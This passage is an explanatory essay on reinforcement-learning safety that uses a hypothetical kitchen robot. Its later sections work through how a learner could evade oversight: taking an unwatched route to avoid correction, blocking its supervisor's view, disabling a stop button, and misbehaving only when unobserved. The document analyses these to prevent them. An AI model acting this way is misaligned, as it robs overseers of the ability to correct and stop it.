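A robot that can avoid contact may take the shortest path without contact, leaving almost no gap. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for points behind two pillars. Each pillar had a radius of 30 mm and drifted by up to 15 mm to either side. The arm could learn the usual layout from experience but received no information about the pillars' drift or size.

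The arm lost 0.05 points per step and a further 0.2 for each step in which its tip was inside a pillar. The simulated pillars were not solid, so the tip could pass through them. Reaching the goal earned 5 points, and smaller terms rewarded progress and smooth movement. After training, the arm's smallest gap from the pillars averaged 9.6 mm. A gap of 50 mm would have earned no extra reward, and the longer path would have taken more steps.

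Hao then added a proximity penalty. For a gap of d millimetres, the arm loses

1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

points per step if d is below 80, and nothing beyond that. At a gap of 9.6 mm this comes to 1.16 points per step, and at 47.9 mm to 0.24. The average smallest gap grew to 47.9 mm.

The gap mattered when Hao tested the trained arms on thicker pillars. In the table, "safe success" means the arm reached its goal without touching a pillar. The last column counts training runs, not individual attempts.

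| Penalties in training | Gap at 30 mm radius | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm | Training runs with at least 50% safe success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Contact, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Contact, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Contact, 0.2, and proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

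A contact penalty 25 or 50 times larger rarely produced a useful margin, because it punishes contact more heavily but still does not punish near misses. The arm did not freeze either. Even with a penalty of 10, it safely reached 90.2% of its goals at the original pillar size. Unlike the agents in the crowd, it had an almost risk-free path. Hao tested only these two larger penalties in full and does not rule out that an even larger one would work.

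The missing information about the pillars does not explain the small gap. Hao retrained the arm with inputs describing each pillar's position and clearance, but without the proximity penalty, it still hit the thickest pillars in 83.1% of attempts.

Hao's proximity penalty and Zhang's shaping both take effect before contact, but only the proximity penalty is meant to change which path is best. If Hao had used the change in this penalty as a potential-based reward, the best path would still have brushed past the pillars.

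With this margin, the arm took a path about 19% longer and failed to reach 5.7% of its goals at the original pillar size, mostly those at the far edge. When Hao doubled the weight of the proximity penalty, the gap grew to 67.8 mm, but in 3 of 10 training runs the arm never learned to reach the goal. The arm also keeps the same distance from the centre of a pillar however thick the pillar is, so its average gap falls to 22.9 mm at the largest size.

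These were pillars in a simulator, and a child moves far less predictably. If the parent objects only when the robot bumps into the child, the robot can carry the hot pan a centimetre from the child's head without being corrected. To teach it to leave more room, the parent would have to object to near misses as well.

### When waiting costs as much as a collision

A designer who worries that a robot will freeze can penalise it for arriving late. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, did this for a wheeled service robot. It trained in a simulated room 10 metres square with up to ten pedestrians and had 20 seconds to reach its goal. The robot earned 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a wall or running out of time.

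With these numbers, the robot never gains by giving up. It averages 50 − 100p points if it drives on with a collision probability of p, and gets −50 if it stands still until time runs out, so driving on scores better even at a 99% risk of a collision. In practice the difference is smaller, because the learning algorithm adds a prediction of later rewards when time runs out. *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) penalizes failing to find a path more than colliding. It ends a run with a penalty of 1,500 if the planner repeatedly finds no safe path, compared with 150 for a fast collision and 50 for a slow one.

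Even a short wait substantially reduces the service robot's reward. It takes 60 actions per second with a discount factor γ of 0.995, so each second of delay cuts the value of arriving by about a quarter, from 50 points to 37. If waiting one second would remove all risk of a collision, setting off immediately would still score better unless the risk was above 13%. The robot also gets up to 1.65 points per second for driving straight towards its goal, and loses 3.8 points per second to the proximity penalty while it waits 35 cm from a person.

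Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 test runs at each of three crowd sizes.

| Pedestrians | Reached the goal safely | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a wall | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Malmir and colleagues consider the collision rate more important than the timeout rate, which on its own would make it seem that the robot had solved the freezing problem. They think the same incentives probably explain both results. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a version with a milder penalty for timeouts.

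The simulated pedestrians are part of the problem. They steer around the robot if it is in front of them and within two metres, but they never slow down for it. In 78% of the collisions with ten pedestrians, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot, and in 38% the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s. Most of these pedestrians walked into a robot that was within their field of view.

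To test whether stopping would help, the researchers added a rule to the trained robot that set its forward speed to zero whenever the estimated time to contact with any pedestrian fell below a threshold. The estimate is the remaining gap divided by the closing speed, so a 1-metre gap closing at 2 m/s gives half a second.

| Stop if contact is closer than | Hit a pedestrian, 5 pedestrians | Hit a pedestrian, 10 pedestrians | Ran out of time, 10 pedestrians |
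|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 3.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 4.1% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 2.0 s | 5.7% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The strictest rule nearly doubled collisions in the largest crowd, because simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. A robot trained with such pedestrians can learn that waiting is dangerous. Malmir and colleagues warn against applying this lesson to real people, because they consider a temporary stop the safer failure around them. They tested the policy on a physical robot only with virtual pedestrians, and they want an explicit limit on collisions before any test with real ones.

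They also found that when they retrained the policy eight times, six of the resulting robots did not move in an empty room, although all eight drove normally when at least one pedestrian was present. An aversion to people cannot easily explain this pattern.

Whether a robot should stop depends on what the people nearby will do and whether the robot is harmless when standing still. The kitchen robot should wait if the child is about to move on and the pan is out of reach. It should back away if the child is running towards it, because a hot pan at head height is dangerous even when it isn't moving. A robot that stops in a doorway may block the only way out.

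A useful wait also ends when the reason for it is gone. If the child has left the kitchen and the robot is still standing with the pan a minute later, it has frozen. Researchers could detect this by logging how long the robot stays still after its path clears.

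## Why an avoided situation stays avoided

A robot learns the value of an action mainly by taking it. An inexperienced robot that stops acting after a few penalties therefore gets no evidence that trying could be safe or useful. The same lack of data can lead a robot to avoid an action that already brings a positive reward on average.

### Quitting after a bad start

Suppose an action gives a robot a reward of +1 four times in five and −3 otherwise. The action's average reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, which is better than the 0 the robot gets for doing nothing. The robot estimates this average from its results so far, and it permanently stops taking the action as soon as the estimate falls below 0.

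| First results | Average | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | Quits |
| +1, −3 | −1 | Quits |
| +1, +1, −3 | −0.33 | Quits |
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | Carries on |

The chance of three gains in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the robot has a 49% chance of quitting within three tries. Three gains are just enough to offset one loss, but later losses can still make the robot quit. With unlimited tries, its chance of ever quitting is 75%.

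The opposite mistake, overrating an action, corrects itself. Suppose another action gives a reward of −1 four times in five and +3 otherwise, for an average of −0.2. A robot that happens to get +3 the first time overrates the action and so keeps taking it, and the −1 rewards eventually pull its observed average below 0.

This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect. The name comes from the image, repeated in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*, of a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the effect to explain why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which others had put down to character or culture. They argued that any learner that repeats what has worked will become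 biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if it has no dislike of risk. In the example, the robot drops the action because its results vary, and would never drop one that returned exactly 0.2 every time.

Slower learning reduces the bias. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the usual update rule moves the estimate halfway to the latest result, so a single −3 lowers even an estimate of +1 to −1. A robot with this rate quits at its first loss, which has an 89% chance of coming within ten tries. With α at 0.1, the robot can take one loss after four gains in a row without quitting. But it then takes longer to drop an action that really is bad, as Denrell and March also recognised.

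### When the wrong feature takes the blame

A robot with cameras hardly ever sees exactly the same thing twice, so it calculates its estimates with a formula or a neural network whose adjustable numbers are shared across many situations. Engineers call this function approximation. A penalty in one situation changes those shared numbers, which changes the estimates for every similar situation. If the robot kept a separate estimate for each situation, a mistaken aversion would affect only that one.

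Suppose the kitchen robot predicts its immediate feedback by adding two weights, one that applies when it is holding a pan and one that applies when the child is near. Both start at 0, and α is 0.5. The robot holds a pan next to the child, and the parent says "no", which counts as −10. The prediction was 0, so the error is −10, and each weight falls by 5.

| Situation | Prediction after the "no" | Prediction after many visits from the child |
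|---|---|---|
| Pan in hand, child near | −10 | −5 |
| Empty hands, child near | −5 | About 0 |
| Pan in hand, nobody near | −5 | −5 |

The child keeps coming into the kitchen whatever the robot does, and nobody objects while the robot's hands are empty. Each visit halves the weight for the child, from −5 to −2.5 to −1.25. The weight for the pan stays at −5 because the robot no longer picks up pans. The robot ends up avoiding every pan, even in an empty kitchen, and has almost no aversion to being near the child. If it then had to carry a mug of boiling tea past the child, it would have almost no learned reason to keep its distance.

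Practice with cold pans in an empty kitchen would bring the weight for the pan back to 0 as well. The two weights would then add up to 0 when the robot holds a hot pan next to the child, so the robot would lose the one lesson the parent wanted to teach. This formula cannot represent a danger that lies in a combination. A third weight for "pan and child together" would solve that. A neural network can learn such combinations, but only if its data include the pan and the child each without the other.

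### Learning traps in people

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied how people learn about this kind of danger. They define a learning trap as a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe and repeat that study's task. Participants see cartoon bees that differ in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two of these features. Participants gain 1 point for approaching a friendly bee, lose 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and earn nothing for avoiding a bee.

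In the original study, some participants saw a result only when they approached a bee. Fewer than 25% of them learned the full rule. Most instead avoided every bee with one of the two dangerous features. In a round of 16 bees, this simpler rule earns 8 points and the full rule earns 12. But the simpler rule never leads to a loss, and participants get no feedback on the friendly bees they avoid, so nothing they see contradicts it. Most participants who found out what every bee was, whether or not they approached it, learned the full rule.

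FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful repeats of this result. In one, the gap between the two feedback groups was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

Li and colleagues tested 215 adults and also reversed the point values, so that approaching the special combination earned 3 points and approaching any other bee lost 1. Among people who saw results only after approaching, the odds of ending with the full rule rather than the simple one were about eight times higher with these frequent losses (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 23.9). The researchers think that losses make people more attentive. Another possible reason is that, with the values reversed, the simple rule leads people to approach too many bees instead of too few. They lose a point on half of the bees they approach, which gives them evidence against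 the rule.

Early bad luck makes the trap more likely. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, gave 456 people a version of the task with three features and controlled the order of the first 24 bees for some groups. The table shows how many people used each rule in the final test.

| Order of the first bees | Simple rule, all results shown | Simple rule, results only after approaching | Full rule, results only after approaching |
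|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5.3% | 21.3% | 48% |
| Dangerous bees before one type of safe bee | 8% | 42.7% | 40% |
| Every type of safe bee before dangerous ones | 3.7% | 28.9% | 54% |

The harmful order is like a kitchen robot carrying its first pan past the child. The order meant to prevent the trap did not result in a smaller share of simple-rule users than the mixed order did, so the evidence that a bad start does harm is stronger than the evidence that a careful start protects.

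People in these experiments tended to prefer simple rules and attend to one feature, and a robot's neural network may have neither tendency. But Rich and Gureckis used computer simulations to show how selective attention can produce the trap, and they expect machines to be susceptible to it. A robot that can't avoid the child but can avoid pans might fall into the trap even without these tendencies, as happened with the two weights.

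### Trying again

One obvious solution is for the robot to explore more. If it kept a separate estimate for every situation and tried every action often enough, the estimates would eventually settle at the right values. Some evidence from people also supports exploring more. Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults in a learning-trap task and understood its true structure better, although exploring could also lead to greater losses.

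It can take a robot a long time to recover this way. Suppose the averaging robot got −3 on its first try and now retries the action in 1% of its opportunities. It needs at least three gains to bring its average back to 0. Three retries take about 300 opportunities, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of them brings another −3. Recovery is even harder when a task has several steps. If the robot has learned to avoid all three steps of a delivery and takes each of them by chance 5% of the time, only one opportunity in 8,000 ends with the pan on the table.

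The bias also remains if the robot takes an action less often instead of dropping it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory of the hot stove effect to such learners. For example, suppose many robots try the first action once, then nine more times if it paid +1 but only once more if it paid −3. The average estimate is 0.28 among robots that began with a gain and −1.4 among those that began with a loss. Over all the robots, the mean estimate is about −0.06, although the action is worth +0.2 and every robot that began with a loss tried it again.

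A training program can also cause the gap in the data. Most programs for robot navigation end the run at the first collision and put the robot somewhere else, so it gets no second attempt at the place where it failed. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead kept simulated robots in the same scene, with the same goal, until they had collided K times. Each collision still loses the robot 10 points, as many as it earns by reaching the goal, and the learning algorithm still treats the collision as a failure with no rewards after it. The program also leaves out the first collision-free step after a collision, so that later rewards do not offset the penalty.

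They trained each method ten times for 50,000 steps and tested it on 50 routes, counting any collision during a test as a failure. A budget of two raised the success rate from 93% to 96% in the training scene and from 74% to 80% in a new one. It more clearly sped up training, with robots reaching success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than with the standard method.

Small retry budgets worked best, and with a budget of 50, robots did worse throughout training than under the standard method. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot fills its data with near-identical collisions. Discarding a collision if the robot had barely turned since the previous one made the size of the budget matter much less.

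The study measured success, not avoidance, and the robots with standard training often failed because they hit things in narrow passages, not because they stayed out of them. It therefore shows that data from difficult places are useful, but not that immediate resets cause the hot stove effect. All training collisions were simulated. Wang and colleagues then ran trained policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one in four cluttered settings. The robots with a budget of two reached their goals, while the others got stuck or collided. The researchers give no success rates for these trials.

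Retrying an avoided action is useful because the outcome is uncertain, but near people a bad outcome may be an injury. The kitchen robot can't be allowed even a few failures that burn a child. A careful parent would stop the robot as soon as it reached for a hot pan with the child in the room, and the robot would then never find out whether it would have waited. So the people with the most reason to supervise a robot closely may also leave it with the least evidence that an avoided action can be safe. The robot can make its mistakes in a simulator instead, but it can learn the wrong lesson about people there, as happened with simulated pedestrians that never slowed down for a robot.

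### Keeping some learned fear

A neural network can lose an aversion that it ought to keep. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a network that estimates the value of each action. Once a DQN has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops getting new examples of the disaster, and old ones drop out of its memory. Training on other situations keeps changing the numbers that all its estimates share, so its estimate for the disaster can drift upwards until the system tries it again. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't.

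In one very simple game, a player on a hill moves left or right and earns more points the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN soon learned to stay away from the edge. As training continued, it began moving right every time, towards the higher rewards, and fell off again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because once the DQN stops falling, the falls and their penalties disappear from its training data. Giving old falls extra weight in training did not help either.

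Their remedy, intrinsic fear, uses a second network that estimates how likely a situation is to lead to a disaster within a set number of steps. It works as follows:

1. When a disaster happens, the program stores the last few situations before it as dangerous and earlier ones as safe.
2. The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples. The dangerous ones stay in storage, so they never become rare in its data.
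3. The program subtracts the estimated danger from the target that the DQN learns to predict.

In its discounted form, the new target is

r + γ × (highest estimated value in s′) − λ × F(s′)

F(s′) is the estimated probability of disaster from the next situation, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight fear gets. In the hill game, the last five steps before a fall were labelled dangerous, and every system with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, five steps of warning came too late to keep the pole up in some runs, so the researchers used 20.

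The fearful system scored more points in all three Atari games tested. It lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost lives about as often as an ordinary DQN. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a robot can lose through accurate fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous situations, the policy learned with fear earns at most λε less per step on average. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. The guarantee is useful only if the job rarely takes the robot into situations labelled dangerous. If the best policy spends 30% of its time in them, the possible loss rises to 0.15.

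The labels can easily become too broad. Suppose 10 of the kitchen robot's 1,000 deliveries end in a burn. Each burn adds five situations to the dangerous store, and each safe delivery adds 20 to the safe store. In both cases, one of those situations is lifting the pan. Lifting then makes up 20% of the dangerous examples and about 5% of the safe ones. Because the fear network trains on equal numbers from each store, it estimates the risk of lifting a pan at 80%, although only 1% of lifts led to a burn. If the robot then stops lifting pans, it adds no more safe examples to correct the estimate.

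*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a later paper on fear as a training signal, points out that the human brain can also inhibit fear and places part of that function in the frontal lobe. Intrinsic fear has no separate mechanism for this, so a designer has to be selective about which events count as disasters. A burn should count, but if every "no" from the parent counted too, the robot would store each misunderstanding as permanently as an injury.

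## Keeping away from the person who gives the feedback

A robot that has learned the wrong lesson needs someone to correct it, but it can also learn to stay away from that person. Suppose the kitchen robot can reach the table by two routes, one past the parent and one through a hallway the parent can't see. The child wanders and is equally likely to be on either route. Taking the hallway means the robot hears "no" less often, but it doesn't make the child any safer.

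### Three factors in an expected penalty

The penalty that a robot can expect from a supervisor is the product of three factors:

expected penalty = chance of a bad act × chance that the supervisor is there and reacts × size of the penalty

The supervisor wants the robot to lower the first factor, but lowering the second raises its score just as much. Suppose each "no" takes 10 points off the kitchen robot's score, and the parent notices and reacts to half of the close passes on the first route.

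| Option | Chance of passing too close to the child | Chance that the parent is there and reacts | Expected penalty | Extra effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush past the parent | 60% | 50% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go carefully past the parent | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Rush through the hallway | 60% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The detour is the robot's best option, and changing the size of the penalty would never make going carefully the best one. The robot does best to rush past the parent if the penalty for a "no" is below about 3.3 points, and to rush through the hallway if it is higher. The extra effort of going carefully already takes away more points than the detour does. With a penalty of 10, going carefully would be best if the parent caught more than about 17% of the close passes in the hallway, or if the extra effort took away less than 0.5 points.

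A robot could also lower the second factor by blocking the parent's view, disabling the stop button or making the parent reluctant to press it. Or it could stay near the parent and be careful only while the parent is watching.

### Planning and association

A robot that plans with a model of its surroundings can compare the two routes in advance. If the model predicts a "no" only where the parent can see the robot, the robot may choose the hallway even if it has never been there.

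A robot without such a model can end up in the hallway because it associates the parent with losing points. Suppose the parent objects to many things, such as a dropped spoon or an open drawer, and the robot loses 5 points in 10% of the time steps it spends in the parent's view, an average of 0.5 points per step. With γ at 0.9, the value estimate for staying in view settles at −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. If nobody objects to anything elsewhere and the robot loses only 1 point by leaving, it scores better by leaving. The parent's presence is now a cue for a low return, even though the parent never objected to the robot being nearby.

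Praise can cancel this effect. If the parent also gave 1 point of praise in half the steps, the average would be 0 and the robot would gain nothing by leaving. Thomaz and colleagues found that people often praise more than they scold, so a robot that counts praise might even learn to stay close to its trainer. RLIF's reward counts only interventions, so a supervisor's presence can only lower the return.

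Once the robot keeps away, the parent has few chances to correct the low estimate, just as the robot that avoided pans had few chances to learn that most were harmless.

We could test whether the robot avoids the parent through planning or association by having the parent fall asleep in a kitchen chair. A robot that plans with an accurate model would have no reason to leave, because a sleeping parent can't punish it. One that learned by association would leave anyway, unless its estimates distinguish a sleeping parent from one who is awake. Either kind of avoidance requires the robot to detect the parent, or something that goes with the parent's presence, and to be free to move away.

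### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning methods that interruptions do not bias. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, carrying now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot does better to stay in and sort, even though nobody has penalised it for going outside.

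Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written the correct reward and that only the interruptions distort it. They want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, and not as an event in its surroundings. The robot learns a base policy, π. The designer also gives it an interruption policy, π(int), such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. In situation s, the robot takes action a with probability

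θ × I(s) × π(int)(s, a) + [1 − θ × I(s)] × π(s, a)

In the simplest case, I(s) is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not. Here θ is the probability that the robot obeys. If θ is 0.9 and someone presses the button, the robot follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy 10% of the time.

The base policy is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it does as well as the best policy would in a world without interruptions. Whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the robot does during them, this must hold for some schedule in which θ rises to 1.

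A robot that accounts for interruptions when it finds the best policy can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example in which γ is 0.5. The robot can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it. It can also earn 1 per step by using a second place, where an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. The robot therefore avoids interruptions by planning to stay in the first place.

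### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules for estimating the return from an action. Like the usual update rule, both move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ × (value of the next situation)

Q-learning sets the value of the next situation to the highest estimate among the actions available there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the robot takes next.

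Suppose the kitchen robot loses 1 point for lifting the pan and ends up next to the parent. There, it estimates a value of 10 for carrying on and 0 for standing still. The parent presses the stop button, so the robot stands still. With γ at 0.9, the two rules move the estimate for lifting the pan towards very different targets.

| Rule | Value of the next situation | Target for lifting the pan |
|---|---|---|
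| Q-learning | 10, for carrying on | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Sarsa | 0, for standing still | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 |

If the parent presses the button every time, Sarsa's estimate for lifting the pan eventually falls below 0, which is the value of leaving the pan alone. Q-learning's estimate does not fall, because it does not take into account what the stop made the robot do.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: the program updates with the estimate for an action picked from the base policy instead of the action the robot was forced to take. In the example, if the base policy would have carried on, the target is the same as in Q-learning.

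These guarantees require the robot to try every action in every situation infinitely often. It can't do so if every press of the button succeeds, so θ has to start below 1. In other words, the robot must sometimes ignore the stop button while it learns. One schedule that works is

chance of choosing at random = c / √n

θ = 1 − c′ / √n

Here n is the number of times the robot has been in the situation, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. With three actions and both constants at 1, the robot has at least a 1/(3n) chance of trying any given action on its nth visit. This lower bound shrinks as n grows, but its sum over all visits is infinite, which is enough for the proof. If both c/√n and c′/√n were replaced by terms that shrink like 1/n, the bound would shrink like 1/n², its sum would be finite, and the proof would no longer work.

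When c′ is 1, the robot obeys 90% of presses after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c′ makes it obey more often but explore more slowly. Few parents would accept a robot that ignores one press in ten while holding a hot pan, so a designer would want this stage of learning to happen in a simulator.

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also assume that there are finitely many situations and that the robot can get from any of them to any other. The second assumption rules out permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised learner in a much larger class of environments where mistakes can be permanent. They leave open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible. One uncertain case they name is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly and includes PPO.

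### When the stop itself lowers the score

Q-learning's protection disappears if the designer also scores the stop as a penalty. Suppose the program subtracts 10 points from the step just before the stop, much as RLIF subtracts 1. The target for lifting the pan becomes

−1 − 10 + 0.9 × 10 = −2

The loss is now part of the reward r, so using the best next action does not remove it. If the parent presses the button every time, the robot gets more reward by leaving the pan alone when the parent is there. The proofs do not cover this case, because they assume that an interruption changes what the robot does but not the reward for each action.

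As with the simulated lander, the same problem occurs without any penalty if the program records the stop as the end of the run. The program then has no next situation to value, so the target is −1 under either rule.

A robot can't learn from stops if the designer removes their effect on its estimates. In the warehouse this loses nothing, since rain has no bearing on whether carrying boxes is the more important job. But the parent presses the button because the robot is about to carry a hot pan past the child. If the robot learns as if nobody had pressed the button, it will try to pass the child again unless another part of the reward teaches it not to. A designer who wants the robot to learn from stops has to let them affect its estimates and find another way to keep it from avoiding the parent.

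Some interruptions should affect the robot's plans. If someone switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should not pick up a hot pan at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong want a robot to prepare for scheduled interruptions without resisting them, which they say may need a completely different solution.

### Several robots and one stop button

A robot can also learn from interruptions that happen to another robot. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Both cars earn points for reaching their destination quickly and lose points for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid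 of being hit.

Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. For example, if it loses 0.3 points per step on average when Adam brakes and 0.1 when it drives too close, it gains 0.2 points per step by tailgating. The car has moved closer to its supervisor to make him less likely to react. Adam still has a working brake, but he may not dare to use it if there is snow on the road.

Giving each car its own safely interruptible learning method would not solve this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so its learning algorithm treats Adam's braking as a normal part of the environment.

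El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't require robots to find the best policy, because robots that adapt to each other often don't. Dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions:

- The robots can still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often, even as θ rises to 1.
- Given the current estimates, the situation and the action, the next update to the estimates does not depend on θ.

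Whether robots meet the second condition depends on what they know about each other's actions. Suppose two robots, A and B, each choose action 0 or action 1, and both earn 1 point if their choices match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. If B already prefers 1 and chooses at random 20% of the time, B picks 0 in 10% of steps without interruptions. If someone tries to interrupt B at every step and θ is 0.9, B picks 0 in only 1% of steps. If A sees only its own actions, choosing 0 seems to be worth 0.1 points without interruptions and 0.01 with them, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

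If A also sees B's actions, it can keep a separate estimate for each combination. "Both choose 0" is worth 1 point however rarely it happens. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that robots that learn this way meet their definition if they explore enough and use a rule such as Q-learning. Interruptions can still make some combinations more common than others. If the robots could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, the interruptions may affect which one they reach. Keeping all these estimates also takes a lot of memory, since five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations in every situation.

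Robots that see only their own actions need a signal whenever someone interrupts any robot in the group. The program can then delete the interrupted steps from every robot's data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works if an interruption depends only on the situation and the actions, not on how the step turns out.

People often break that condition. Suppose the kitchen robot carries a pan 100 times, the pan tips on 10 of those trips, and the parent presses the stop button each time. If the program deletes those steps, the remaining data contain 90 trips on which nothing went wrong, and the robot learns that pans never tip.

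The proofs cover robots that store each estimate separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push robots into. They suggest training it more often on steps that come long after the last interruption, but they did not test this.

### Evidence of robots avoiding their trainers

No published experiment appears to show a physical robot learning to avoid the person who corrected it. Both papers on safe interruptibility contain proofs and constructed examples, but neither tests a robot. The closest evidence from simulation is the lander that stayed away from the ground, but its supervisor was not in the simulated world, so the lander could not avoid the supervisor. The claim that a robot would similarly avoid a nearby person is an inference from how value estimates work.

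Many experiments would not reveal this behaviour even if it were common. A robot arm bolted to a table cannot leave its operator, and the sidewalk robot could not get away from its supervisor, who walked along with it. Researchers also usually measure how well the robot does its task, not how far it stays from its trainer. To test for avoidance directly, they could give two groups of mobile robots the same penalties, one group from a visible person and the other from a hidden operator, then compare how far the robots stay from people.

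In one study with a physical robot, the designers ruled out part of this avoidance in advance. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'* (Förster, Saunders and colleagues, 2018), people taught object names to iCub, a child-like humanoid. Some objects were forbidden, and participants pushed the robot's arm back if it reached for one. The push switched the robot's internal motivation to negative, and it frowned and looked at the participant's face for longer. The robot also turned its head away when it disliked an object, but the designers had changed the program so that a push would not trigger this. The robot was learning words, so the experiment could not show whether it would have learned to avoid its teachers.

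A robot in a shopping mall kept away from people who mistreated it, but its designers had written the rule. *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* reports that children in the mall repeatedly blocked the robot's path and sometimes kicked and punched it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* presents an escape routine as the solution. According to Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, the robot steers clear of people who are 1.40 metres tall or shorter, especially in groups, and moves towards taller ones. Height is a crude cue, so the rule also keeps the robot away from children who would have treated it well. If a robot learned to associate punishment with a parent's presence, that cue could be just as crude.

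Other researchers have given robots an artificial fear signal that, with experience, responds to circumstances that tend to come before harm. Such a robot might learn to fear a person who hits it. This would be closer to avoiding a trainer, although people who hit a robot usually aren't trying to correct what it did.

Psychologists have long warned that punishment can drive animals and people away from whoever delivers it. Azrin and Holz listed this among punishment's main disadvantages. Much of their evidence came from pigeons shocked by an apparatus, so it bears more directly on escape from a punishing situation than from a person. These findings make the behaviour plausible in a robot, but we can't tell from them how often it would occur.

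Current guidance on interruptions is mostly about protecting the means of stopping a system. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems or use a stop button. In a case study of the software agent OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. Such a switch would prevent the kitchen robot from disabling its button, but the robot could still carry the pan through the hallway, where the parent doesn't see a reason to press the button.

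Some guidance also recommends ways to pause or redirect an agent without ending its whole task. This could reduce the robot's incentive to avoid the parent. With γ at 0.9, a one-step pause reduces the return the robot still expects by 10%, while a stop that ends the run eliminates all of it.

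## Behaving differently when nobody is watching

A robot can escape its supervisor's penalties without leaving the room by misbehaving only when the supervisor isn't watching. The kitchen robot might wait for the child when the parent is looking but squeeze past when the parent turns away. A penalty can teach this if it comes only when a supervisor is present and the robot can detect the supervisor or a sign that the supervisor is there.

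### One shortcut, two value estimates

Suppose a shortcut past the child saves the kitchen robot 2 points of effort. The parent is in the kitchen half the time and, when there, always penalizes the shortcut by 30 points.

| What the robot can detect | Value of the shortcut | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
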